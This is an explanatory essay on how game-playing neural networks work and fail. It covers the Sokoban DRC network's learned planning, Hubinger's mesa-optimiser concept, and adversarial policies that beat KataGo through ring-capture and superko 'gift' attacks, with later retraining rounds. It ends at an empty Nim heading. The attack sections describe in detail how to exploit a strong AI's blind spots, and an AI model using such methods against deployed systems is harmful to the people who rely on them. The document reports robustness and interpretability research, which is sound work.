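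Guez and colleagues called their network a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. A ConvLSTM is a convolutional layer with a memory. Most later work examines DRC(3,3), which has three such layers and runs all of them three times before each move, so a board goes through nine layers before the player acts. The third layer's output feeds back into the first layer on the next pass. Each layer outputs 32 channels, which are grids with one number for every square of the board. Like KataGo, the network combines information from 3 by 3 neighbourhoods with averages and maxima over the whole board.

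The DRC receives an image of the board and has no built-in model of what a push does. One later copy gains 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and loses 1 for taking a box off and 0.1 for every step. Guez and colleagues compared the original DRC with networks that had planning built into their structure. After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of new levels, versus 84% for a network that simulates future positions with a model of the game and 56% for one that mirrors a classical planning algorithm. A large convolutional network without memory solved 96%, so a network can solve most of these levels without carrying a plan from one move to the next.

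### Behaviour that suggests planning

Guez and colleagues looked for three signs of planning in the network's behaviour, starting with generalisation. A DRC(3,3) trained only on levels with four boxes lost 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven, while a smaller version with one layer and one pass lost 18.5%. They also tested how well the network learned from less data. When trained on 10,000 levels instead of 900,000, the DRC(3,3) had a solve rate 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on its training levels, compared with a gap of 33.5 points for the smaller version.

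The third sign was that the network did better with extra time. Guez and colleagues held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept processing the same board. On medium-difficulty levels, which a weaker DRC had failed ten times, the solve rate rose by about 5%. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network and measured the 4.7-point gain mentioned earlier, from 76.6% to 81.3%. They used six extra steps, although their later paper mentions ten.

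The gain is a net figure, because with six extra steps the network solved 6.9% of levels that it had previously failed but failed 2.2% that it had previously solved. In the levels that it solved only with the extra time, it had been putting its first box on a target about four steps too early. In one of them, without the extra time, it first pushed a box one square to the right, then blocked the way for a third box by pushing a second towards its target. With the extra time, it placed the second box first and solved the level.

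Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the network sometimes gains time before a push by walking the player in a loop back to the same square without touching a box, even though every step lowers the score. The researchers counted 13,702 of these loops on medium levels, and most started in the first five steps. This version of the network has no action for standing still, so walking in a loop is the only way to delay a push.

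Several results suggest that the loops serve to improve the plan. At the start of a loop, a probe that reads the network's planned pushes is less accurate than at the same point in other levels (51% against 68%, on a measure explained below). Its accuracy then rises by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 outside loops. Forcing the network to wait for six steps at the start removes about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of waiting steps, the player followed its original path for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels. They also trained networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, and these networks replaced many of their loops with waiting.

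Training therefore seems to reward pacing because it gives the network time to compute, but the network need not represent that it is stalling. A probe for whether the player was currently in a loop did poorly, scoring 31%, compared with 13% for always answering yes.

### Reading the plan and changing it

Heuristics could also produce this behaviour, so Bush and colleagues looked inside a DRC(3,3) for evidence that it met their three conditions: forming plans, evaluating them and acting on them.

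The researchers probed for two concepts on every square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct labels depend on the network's later moves, so the researchers first had to let it play each level to the end.

The probes were linear and very small. To label a square, a probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer's memory held for that square. Since most squares are labelled "never", ordinary accuracy would reward a probe for always giving that answer. Bush and colleagues used the F1 score instead, averaged over the five labels. For a single label it is

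F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. The probes scored far higher than baseline probes that saw the raw board. Giving them the neighbouring squares as well barely helped, so the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

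The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Within the first few moves, they often form a full solution. The routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and several can grow at once. When Bush and colleagues held the player still for five steps, the predictions became steadily more accurate over the 15 extra passes this gave the network.

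The network also revises routes that would fail. In one level built to test this, it at first plans to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target. But the box would then block the corridor, so the player couldn't get to the side needed to push it further or reach another box beyond it. Within a few passes, the network replaces this route with a longer one that works. In other levels, the researchers added or removed a wall partway through, and the network changed its plan to fit.

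To test whether the network acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the activations at squares on the short route. At the square where the long route begins, they added the probe's direction for that route's first step. With these edits made to the third layer, the network solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of cases when the edit targeted the player's path, and in 80.6% when it targeted a box's path. With random vectors of similar length, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

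This is good evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples in hand-built levels. Evaluation would produce a switch from a blocked route to an open one, but the arrows alone do not show how the network detects the problem. Researchers had to examine the weights to find that out.

### One box and two equal routes

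In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could read the plan without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and found that many, which they call path channels, stand for a direction of movement. If a "box down" channel is active on a square, the network plans to push a box down from that square. There are 20 path channels for boxes, 10 for the player and 29 that combine several directions.

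In a level modelled on one of theirs, a box stands on row 3, column 3, and the target is on row 6, column 6, counting from the top left. A block of wall fills the four squares between them, on rows 4 and 5 and columns 4 and 5. The player can push the box down three squares and then right three, or right three and then down three. Each route takes six pushes:

| Route | Active in "box down" | Active in "box right" |
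|---|---|---|
| Down, then right | column 3, rows 3, 4 and 5 | row 6, columns 3, 4 and 5 |
| Right, then down | column 6, rows 3, 4 and 5 | row 3, columns 3, 4 and 5 |

The routes conflict on only one square, the one where the box stands. There the first route needs "down" and the second needs "right".

The plan begins in the layers that process the image, whose weights respond to boxes and targets and activate path channels on or near them. In this level, the "down" and "right" channels both become active on the box's square. "Right" also becomes active on the square to the left of the target, and "down" on the square above the target. At this point the network has marked the two ends of each route but not the squares between them.

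Other weights then extend these fragments. A convolution's weights form a small grid, called a kernel, that the layer applies around every square. In the "down" channels, one kernel activates a square if the square above it is active, which extends a route forward from the box, and another activates a square if the one below it is active, which extends a route back from the target. Other kernels connect different directions, so a run of "down" can turn into a run of "right". The kernels for going straight have larger weights than those for turning, so a route normally turns only when it can't continue straight.

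These kernels contain part of a model of the game, since they encode which square a box reaches when the player pushes it. The network learned this from rewards. Each kernel shifts the activity by about one square, but the network has several layers and passes, so a route can grow by several squares between moves. Negative values at walls and targets stop the route from growing too far.

Once both routes are in place, the two directions compete on the box's square. Each direction has a positive weight to itself and negative weights to the others, so a small lead grows. A toy calculation illustrates this. By the end of training, the average weight from a direction to itself is about 0.5, and to another direction about −0.2. Suppose that "down" has a slightly larger weight to itself, 0.55, and that both start at 1:

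new down = 0.55 × down − 0.2 × right

new right = 0.5 × right − 0.2 × down

After one update the values are 0.35 and 0.30, after two they are 0.13 and 0.08, and after three they are 0.057 and 0.014. The value for "right" becomes negative on the fourth update. Both values shrink because the calculation omits the signals that keep arriving from the rest of each route, but the ratio between them grows at every update.

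The real network does much the same. Its weights give "down" a slight advantage over "right", which breaks the tie. In the level that Taufeeque and colleagues show, the network settles on a direction by the last pass before the player's second move. They tested the mechanism directly by setting the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, which removes only the competition. Both routes then stayed active, as predicted.

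Suppose there is also a wall on row 6, column 4, which blocks the box on the route that starts with "down". The wall produces a negative value in the "right" channel, and the kernels that extend routes also carry this value back along the route towards the box. This weakens the route's activity until "right" is stronger than "down" on the box's square, so the network has in effect backtracked.

Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated this on a 20 by 20 level where the route growing back from the target first runs into a dead end. When they changed the negative values at the dead end to positive ones, the network kept the bad route and planned to push the box through the wall. They repeated the test in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had just faded next to a square with a negative value. Making that value positive preserved the plan in 85.1% of cases for channels that store distant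 moves, but only in 48.9% for channels that store near-future moves. The lower rate may be partly because negative values in the near-future channels also come from the competition between directions.

The network needs both groups of channels because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. The first group covers roughly the next 10 moves, and the second covers moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The competition applies only to the first group, so the network can keep a later push in the second group and transfer it to the first once the earlier push is done.

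The network then turns the chosen route into a move. The player's channels copy the box's route, shifted by one square because the player has to stand behind the box to push it. They also add a path from the player to the square behind the box. Another set of channels picks out the path's direction at the player's current square. A last set copies this direction to the whole board, where the output layers read it. After each move, the new image of the board makes the network remove the completed step from its plan.

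### What the channels do, and what probes miss

To measure how much the path channels matter, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a channel had carried over from earlier moves and recomputed its value from a single view of the board. This removes the stored plan and leaves short-term computation mostly intact. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also tested a random 37 of them, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. Most of the stored plan is therefore in the path channels, though the 10.5% drop means that the other channels also contribute.

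They also edited channels to make the player choose a different move, and compared the results with the probes from their 2024 work:

| What the researchers edited | Edits that produced a different intended move |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next move over the board | 99.7% |
| Channels for the next move on the player's square | 98.9% |
| Path channels for boxes | 86.3% |
| Probe for boxes | 82.5% |
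| Path channels for the player | 53.2% |
| Probe for the player | 20.7% |

The first two results are unsurprising, since those channels come directly before the output. For the player's path, editing the channels works more than twice as often as editing along the probe's direction, but for boxes the advantage is within the margin of error.

The 2024 results show that a probe can predict well even when edits along its direction rarely have the intended effect. The probe for the player's path had an F1 score of 72.3%, but edits along its direction changed the move as intended only 7.1% of the time on average. The 20.7% in the table is higher because it counts a success if any one of the alternative directions works. A probe for which box the player would push next had an F1 score of 74.2% and an average effect of 5.5%. The box-path probe did best on both measures, with an F1 score of 86.4%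 and an average effect of 49.3%. It could also predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

A probe that predicts well can still be a poor tool for editing a network, because it is trained only to predict. If two channels are active together, the probe may use both, even if the network uses only one of them to choose a move. Suppose a probe gives a weight of 0.6 to a path channel, which the network uses, and 0.8 to a channel that is merely active at the same time. The smallest edit that raises the probe's output by 10 adds 6 to the path channel and 8 to the other, since 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 8 = 10. Only 3.6 of the 10 points come from the path channel, so the network may still follow its old plan even though the probe's output now indicates a very different one.

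But an edit can also fail when the probe has correctly identified a property the network uses. The 2024 edits changed one square at a time, which conflicted with the rest of the plan, and the network often returned to its original route. Edits also tended to fail when they called for a push that would have trapped a box against a wall. A low score in such a test is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the property.

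How often edits work also depends on the setting. Bush and colleagues changed the player's path in over 90% of their levels, far more than the 7.1%, but they edited several squares, repeated most of the edits at every step, and used levels where the player could take either route and still solve the puzzle. Taufeeque and colleagues tested single moves on hard levels, where the boxes' routes usually dictate where the player has to go. In a simple level with two equally good paths for the player, their edits could also determine which one the player took. The player's channels seem to control the move mainly when the player isn't pushing a box.

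### Failures and unexplained parts

Without extra thinking time, the network fails 0.7% of ordinary levels, 23.4% of medium ones and 57.2% of hard ones. Some of these failures fit the account well. The network may lose a level by making an irreversible push before the routes have settled, and extra thinking time at the start prevents some of these errors.

The network fails on long routes for a different reason. On boards larger than those in training, activity fades as a route grows, so the two ends may never meet. The network solved levels of up to 15 by 15 squares with a long zigzag corridor but failed at 16 by 16, however much computing time it had. Scaling up the weights, as in the 40 by 40 level mentioned earlier, kept routes active for longer and let the network solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25.

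A third failure is harder to explain. In one level, the network puts a box on a target, removes it, puts a second box on the same target and repeats this until time runs out. Taufeeque and colleagues report that such cases are rare. In the mechanism they describe, directions compete within a single square, which would not stop two boxes from having routes to the same target. Yet Bush and colleagues saw the network reassign boxes to different targets when their routes conflicted. Some mechanism must usually resolve these conflicts, but nobody has identified it.

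The network also sometimes pushes one box part of the way, switches to another and returns to the first, which can save steps. The account does not explain when or why the network switches boxes, or why moving an obstacle or the player by one square can change the chosen route for no apparent benefit.

The account of the channels also has gaps. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96, and their labels describe the others only approximately. When they used the positions of objects and future moves to predict each channel's activity, the correlation averaged 0.66 for the box channels and 0.51 for the player channels. Many individual kernels differ from the idealised pattern seen in the average. To simplify the analysis, the researchers mostly ignored one part of the layers' memory, although replacing it with its average lowered performance by 21%.

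Four more copies of the DRC(3,3), trained from different random starting weights, also developed path channels and kernels that extend routes, and most showed the same pattern of competition. This suggests that the DRC(3,3) tends to learn these parts, but it doesn't show that networks of other designs solve Sokoban in the same way. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that a convolutional network without memory also represents future box moves. That network computes its plan afresh at every move, so it can't improve the plan by waiting.

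### The claim of a learned optimiser

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimiser" for a trained system that itself pursues goals through internal reasoning. Its goals could differ from the ones its training rewarded. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote that their network shows that mesa-optimisers exist.

They argue that the path channels resemble a value function, which estimates how good each action would be in each situation. Targets produce positive values and obstacles produce negative ones, the kernels carry both along the routes, and the network chooses the direction with the highest value. These values differ from the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every step, because the channels do not represent the length of a route.

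They tested this last point by giving the network two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill in. It chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. The network therefore favours the route that connects first. In normal play this is usually the shorter one, because it takes fewer passes to build.

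This experiment can also count as evidence against the claim. A value function should predict how well things will go, but the activity in these channels seems to depend on how quickly a route connects and on fixed biases, such as the one for "down" over "right". Water spreading through a maze from both ends would find a short path without evaluating anything. In 2024, the same group had concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans, assign a value to each and choose the best. They found no sign of separate values for different plans. The thinking time a level required was also only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

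The later work weakens that conclusion. Two routes can coexist for several passes, obstacles count against them, and one suppresses the other. This is a form of search, and it comes closer to meeting Bush and colleagues' second condition than their own examples could show. I would call the network a learned planner, since researchers can read its plans, identify weights that build them, and change its behaviour by editing them.

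The case that the network is an optimiser with its own goal is weaker, because nobody has separated a goal from the procedure that finds routes. A stronger test would change which squares the network treats as targets, without changing the board, and check whether the same kernels build routes to the new squares.

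## Why strong Go programs misjudge circular groups

KataGo is far stronger than any human Go player, yet it regularly loses one kind of position that a near-beginner could save. These losses are more surprising than the mistakes of the Sokoban network, which fails more than half of its hard levels.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, can never be captured, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, so losing a large group usually loses the game.

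### How KataGo loses a ring

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned from games against KataGo instead of against itself. Its search ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. The researchers blocked that trick with a hand-written rule and repeated the training. The new adversary won by capturing rings of stones. Training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

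In a typical game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passes 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary starts a small square group that looks dead by ordinary standards. KataGo surrounds this group with a ring of connected stones. Over the next hundred moves or more, the adversary encloses the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could save the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find, but it plays elsewhere and loses it. In most games that KataGo loses this way, its estimate stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses just one move before the capture.

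| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits | 95.7% of 1,052 |
| 1 million visits | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% of 50 |

The first two rows are for KataGo with the rule against early passing, and the last two are for KataGo without it. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. The adversary itself ranked at about novice level on a public Go server, and one of the researchers, also a novice, beat it.

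Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and won one game after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would beat practically anyone. Since a person can learn the method and apply it in new games, the flaw must involve a general kind of position rather than one memorised sequence of moves.

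More search reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. Wang and colleagues took ten lost games and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. With 1,600 visits, it had chosen a losing move in all ten; with 500,000, it chose a winning move in eight. But an adversary trained against deeper search sets its traps earlier, on average 8.4 moves before the capture instead of 6.4. In five positions from games where KataGo had used a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

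An explanation has to start with the network, because its estimates guide the search. If the network gives the saving move a low probability and rates the ring as safe after other moves, the search is unlikely to examine the danger until the capture is close.

### Two channels in layer 26

Wang and colleagues built pairs of positions that were almost identical, except that one had a complete ring and the other a broken one. One pair, taken from a real game, differed only in the colour of a single stone. The difference changed the score by at most one point and did not affect any group's liberties or safety, or the best next moves. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. The ring itself must therefore cause the error, because hardly anything else had changed.

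The researchers then ran both boards through the network without search and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The two sets were fairly similar in layer 25. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly over the whole board, most clearly two labelled M4 and K15. The same two channels stood out in a simple position built by hand, and more faintly in a position where the ring was safe. As a control, the researchers changed a stone in a ring that was already broken and stayed broken after the change. M4 and K15 showed nothing unusual.

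Wang and colleagues also compared the original network with one of KataGo's later versions, which had trained on ring positions. Given the same ring, the two networks differed most visibly in M4 and K15, so training against the attack had changed the same channels that responded to breaking the ring.

Wang and colleagues caution that M4 and K15 may not be the root cause of the misjudgement, because the original and retrained networks begin to diverge gradually after layer 11 and differ sharply from about layer 21. A channel that changes over the entire board could simply carry the result of the misjudgement, such as an estimate of who is winning. The sign of the difference depends on whose turn it is, which would fit that interpretation.

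Activation patching could distinguish between these possibilities. A researcher would run the network on the intact ring but replace the activations of channels M4 and K15 with those from a run on the broken ring. If KataGo's evaluation fell to a realistic level, that would indicate that the two channels carry the error to the output. If it barely moved, the error would reach the output by another route. Wang and colleagues suggest intervening on these channels, but their evidence comes from changing the board and comparing networks, not from changing the channels.

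### Counting round and round

David Wu, KataGo's developer, proposed an explanation in a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Because information in a convolutional network moves only between neighbouring points, a natural way to judge a large group would be for each stone to pass along a running total of liberties:

clockwise message sent = liberties touching this stone + clockwise message received

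A second message travels in the opposite direction by the same rule. Each stone's count for the whole group is the sum of its own liberties and the two messages it receives. This method works if the group has ends, because the messages stop there, but on a ring they keep going around.

Suppose 16 black stones form a ring around the edge of a 5 by 5 square. The ring has four liberties, each touching a different stone, and the white group that encloses it has six. White needs four moves to capture the ring and Black needs six to capture the white group, so Black has to act early to save the ring.

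Turning one black stone white breaks the ring and leaves the other 15 stones in a bent line. If the changed stone touched none of the liberties, the correct count is still four. Every message reaches an end of the line within 14 steps. Each stone then has the correct count of four liberties, and additional layers don't change it.

In the restored ring, a stone with no liberties of its own receives one message travelling clockwise and one travelling anticlockwise. After 16 steps, each message has counted all four liberties, so the stone's total is eight. The total rises to 16 after 32 steps and 24 after 48. A network that relied on this count would judge that Black is comfortably ahead in the race and would play elsewhere.

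According to Wu, the small rings of stones around an eye should cause no trouble, because a few layers can process the whole shape at once and such rings appear in almost every game. A correct method for large rings would have to record where each part of the total came from, which is harder to learn and uses more of the network.

The second half of the explanation is that training games rarely expose the network's mistake. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training puts little pressure on the network to replace a method that fails only on them. Even when a large ring does occur, it often survives, as Wu points out under the name lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, a thread on a Go forum. The double counting then does no harm, and the network learns nothing about its mistake from that game.

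One LessWrong commenter doubted that this explanation was complete, since KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group's liberties lie inside it. Wu replied that this supports the hypothesis, because KataGo handles surrounded groups well when the surrounding stones don't form a ring and fails when they do, whether most of the liberties are inside or outside the ring. Wu also tested ring positions on the networks of three other Go programs, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and MiniGo, which also misjudged them badly. Wu was more than 70% confident that the explanation is broadly right.

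A harder problem for the hypothesis is that KataGo doesn't have to count liberties unaided, because a hand-written program supplies the counts as part of the network's input. Long before the ring attack, lightvector had reported that supplying the counts made blind spots about liberty shortages "go away entirely, at least as far as I can tell". If the input contains the ring's liberties, a miscount of them can't fully explain why KataGo doesn't respond to the danger.

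The hypothesis may still hold in a broader form. In Wu's forum version, the network counts eyes as well as liberties, and counting a single eye twice would make a doomed ring look permanently safe. Or the network may keep a running total of something vaguer, such as how many moves a group can safely ignore. These versions differ in other predictions, but they all predict an error only when the ring is complete, so comparing intact and broken rings can't distinguish between them.

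### How a Go network reads ladders

The closest thing to a traced mechanism for judging a group's safety involves a different pattern, the ladder, in which one player chases a few stones diagonally across the board. Each turn, the fleeing player has only one way to escape and the chaser has only one way to continue. The chase ends in capture at the edge of the board unless a stone of the fleeing player's colour lies in its path. Such a stone, called a ladder breaker, can be many points away from where the chase begins.

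Haoxing Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) studied how Leela Zero, a Go program separate from the chess engine Leela, detects ladder breakers. Du chose it over KataGo because KataGo receives information about ladders and liberties as input, while Leela Zero has to work them out from the stones.

Du generated 50 pairs of boards, one with a breaker and one without, and measured the average log probability of the move that continues the chase. These averages corresponded to probabilities of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. Du then patched activations from the network's run on the board with the breaker into its run on the board without it. Patching only channel 118 in the first five layers produced 79.9% of the full change in log probability, equivalent to cutting the probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel produced 15.7% of the change.

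This intervention shows that Leela Zero's choice depends on channel 118. The layer 26 comparison included no such intervention. The timing also fits Wu's account of information passing between neighbours. Each of Leela Zero's layers can carry information at most two points in any direction, and the network detects the breaker about as early as that limit allows.

Du was less successful at explaining how the channel gets its value. The 154 most important combinations of layer and channel that feed it reproduced only 31.5% of the full effect. The channel also responds almost the same way when Du moves a stone to remove the ladder, so some other part of the network must recognise the ladder itself. Channel 118 covers only one of the four directions in which a ladder can run, and the other directions appear to have similar channels.

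Du had hoped to find signs of internal search. A few channels seemed to play out the chase, but they did not affect the network's choice. Because the judgement is ready by the fifth layer, Du concluded that Leela Zero judges ladders with simple heuristics. If it judges large groups similarly, its failure on rings would come from applying a heuristic to positions where that heuristic doesn't work. As a next step, Du proposed looking for a liberty-counting mechanism that would explain the ring attack.

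### Testing the hypothesis on a transformer

If passing information between neighbours causes the error, a network that can compare distant points directly might avoid it, though Wu did not know whether it would. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training one such network, a vision transformer, to play Go. They trained it through self-play, as for KataGo, and estimated that it reached the level of the best human players with 32,768 visits per move. It also won two of three games against professionals, according to the project's web page *Vision transformer*.

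The transformer misjudged rings too. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so even this low rate is higher than expected against such a strong program. After further training against the transformer, an adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a ring attack at that level of search.

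Convolution is therefore not necessary for the error. Wu's account could still be correct for KataGo, with the transformer failing for a different reason, or the transformer could have learned a similar running total even though its design doesn't require one. Both programs learned from self-play, in which large rings are rare, and Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely remaining cause. A program that plays only itself has no opponent that can attack rings effectively, so its mistakes about them aren't exploited.

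Other evidence suggests that the rarity of circular groups matters more than self-play itself. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained Go networks on a million games between strong human players. In tests based on 24 of the ring adversary's games, the attack's measured success was 70.44% against a purely convolutional network and 23.91% against one that alternated convolutional and transformer layers. The convolutional network had learned from human games and still misjudged rings, which are also rare in human play. The mixed network's lower figure shows that architecture matters too, although the change didn't remove the problem.

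### Retraining KataGo on rings

If rings are too rare in training, adding more of them should help. In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that about 0.08% of self-play games started from positions with rings, many of them chosen by hand. Some of these positions showed the same group with different numbers of liberties or eyes, so that the network would have to learn what determines whether the ring survives. Wu later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Within two months, the network's predictions had changed dramatically in many ring positions.

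By May 2023, the original adversary won only 5.9% of games against KataGo without search and none against KataGo with a moderate amount of search. But the researchers could train the adversary further against each new version, and every time it found another kind of ring that worked:

| KataGo version | KataGo's search per move | Games won by the retrained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 visits | 47% |
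| December 2023 | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 visits | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% |

The rings differ in size, position and the shape of the group inside them. The ring that beat the May 2024 version, for example, is larger than the original. These differences are minor to a human player, who can defend against each ring about equally easily. Learning to handle one kind evidently helps KataGo little against the others. The adversary's skill was also specific to the version it trained against. After it trained against the May 2023 version, its win rate against the older KataGo fell from 97.3% to 55.8%.

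Tseng and colleagues also ran the contest for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. Each time, KataGo soon beat the previous adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. The final adversary still won 42% of games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits, again with a ring. A separately trained adversary won 81% of games against that KataGo at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Its training used less than 5% of the computing used to train that KataGo.

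These results count against the idea that retraining taught KataGo a general method for rings. A network that had learned to stop counting after one lap could handle a larger ring or a different group inside it. KataGo seems instead to have learned corrections for particular kinds of ring, much as Othello-GPT seems to have separate rules for separate lines of discs. The changes in M4 and K15 after retraining may be part of such a correction. Wang and colleagues measured them only in versions from early in retraining, before the later variants appeared.

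People need more skill to beat the retrained versions. Pelrine failed more than 20 times against the December 2023 version at 512 visits before winning, according to *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website. The winning plan included a threat to cut off and capture some of KataGo's stones, which gave Pelrine an obvious reason to play a move that also removed one of the ring's liberties. With the larger ring, Pelrine beat the same version at 4,096 visits after only two failures.

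### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues found a second weakness in the December 2023 version that has nothing to do with rings. It involves the superko rule, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. The attack works like this:

1. The adversary builds a group inside KataGo's territory that should die because it has only one eye.
2. KataGo plays a needless stone next to this group, which lets the adversary capture two stones.
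3. KataGo would normally recapture one stone at once, but that would restore an earlier position, so the superko rule forbids it.
4. The adversary uses the extra turn to make a second eye, and the dead group comes back to life.

In one game on the project's website, KataGo gives away two stones at move 344, and the adversary has its second eye by move 347. The same thing happens on the other side of the board about 20 moves later, and KataGo loses. The adversary won 91% of its games this way when KataGo used 512 visits.

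KataGo's input marks moves that the superko rule forbids, and KataGo trained under that rule, so it had the information it needed. But the rule almost never affects which move is best, and in ordinary games giving up two stones in this shape is usually harmless. The network's predictions in these positions don't change when the superko rule changes, which suggests that it learned to judge the shape without learning the exception.

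Rarity in training can therefore explain both attacks, while double counting can explain only one. Search also helps more against the gift attack than against the circular one. In the gift attack, the consequences of KataGo's mistake appear within two or three moves, so a deeper search usually finds the problem, and the adversary's win rate falls as KataGo searches more. Pelrine could reproduce this attack only against KataGo without search, and failed at 256 and 512 visits. A circular group can be doomed many moves before its capture, so search has much less chance to correct the network.

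### What remains unexplained

In August 2026, KataGo released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, a notice from a company that sells game analysis, reports significantly stronger play and fewer misreadings in complicated fights. It includes no test on rings, and it is still an open question whether the new networks misjudge them. The earlier vision transformer failed, which is a good reason not to assume that the new design solves the problem, though the 2026 networks are stronger and may have seen many more rings in training.

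No published account seems to explain the full mechanism in any KataGo network, either. Wang and colleagues located a difference between intact and broken rings, but did not establish what M4 and K15 represent, which earlier computation goes wrong, or whether KataGo's choice of move depends on the two channels. Wu's hypothesis may describe the earlier computation, but its predictions appear to be untested. In the example above, a message completes three laps of a 16-stone ring in 48 steps, but only one lap of a 48-stone ring. If the network counts this way, it should overestimate the liberties of short rings more than those of long rings with the same number of liberties. Adding one liberty to a short ring should also raise the network's estimate more than adding one to a long ring.

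Researchers could also test the retrained networks by taking a new kind of ring that still beats KataGo, changing one stone to break it, and checking whether M4 and K15 respond. If they do, the channels detect rings in general, and the remaining error lies in how KataGo uses that information. If they stay the same while the evaluation changes, some other part of the network must be causing KataGo to misjudge the new ring.

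## Parity games that self-play fails to master

Networks trained by self-play make mistakes in many ordinary Nim positions, even though the game has a complete solution that a child can learn. KataGo's blind spots, by contrast, occur in rare positions of Go, which nobody has solved.

### How to win at Nim

Nim starts with several piles of objects. Two players take turns, and on each turn a player removes one or more objects from a single pile. Whoever takes the last object wins.

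To find the best move, a player writes each pile's size in binary and adds up the columns without carrying. A column with an odd number of 1s gives 1, and a column with an even number gives 0. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 look like this:

| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum without carrying | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The result, 010 (2 in decimal), is the nim-sum. Charles Bouton proved in 1901 that the player to move can force a win unless the nim-sum is 0. A winning move makes it 0, which here means flipping the twos digit of one pile. That would turn 3 into 1, 4 into 6 or 5 into 7, but players can only remove objects, so the only winning move is to reduce the pile of 3 to 1.

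The opponent now faces 1, 4 and 5. Any move changes at least one digit of one pile, so the nim-sum can't stay at 0, and the first player can always bring it back to 0. The piles keep shrinking until the first player takes the last object.

Nim is an impartial game, which means both players have the same moves available in every position. By the Sprague–Grundy theorem, every position in an impartial game where the last player to move wins is equivalent to a single Nim pile. *Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond* (2025) uses the theorem to simplify game trees. Because of this equivalence, a weakness at Nim may also affect other impartial games, although the size of the equivalent pile can be very hard to compute.

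### Why parity is hard to learn from examples

Each digit of the nim-sum is a parity, which records whether a count is odd or even. Adding or removing one object can change which player wins. For example, the player to move loses with piles of 1, 4 and 5, but wins with 1, 4 and 4.

*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) contrasts parity games with chess and Go, where part of the board usually gives a fair idea of who is winning. An extra queen is good evidence that a player is ahead, wherever the other pieces are. But if the binary digits in a column are random and one of them is hidden, the others give no information about whether the number of 1s is odd.

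This is a problem for networks because training changes the weights in small steps, each meant to reduce the error a little. With 20 random digits, a rule that correctly combines 19 of them predicts the parity no better than chance. A network that has learned most of the rule therefore gets almost no reduction in error to guide further training.

### Self-play with five, six and seven piles

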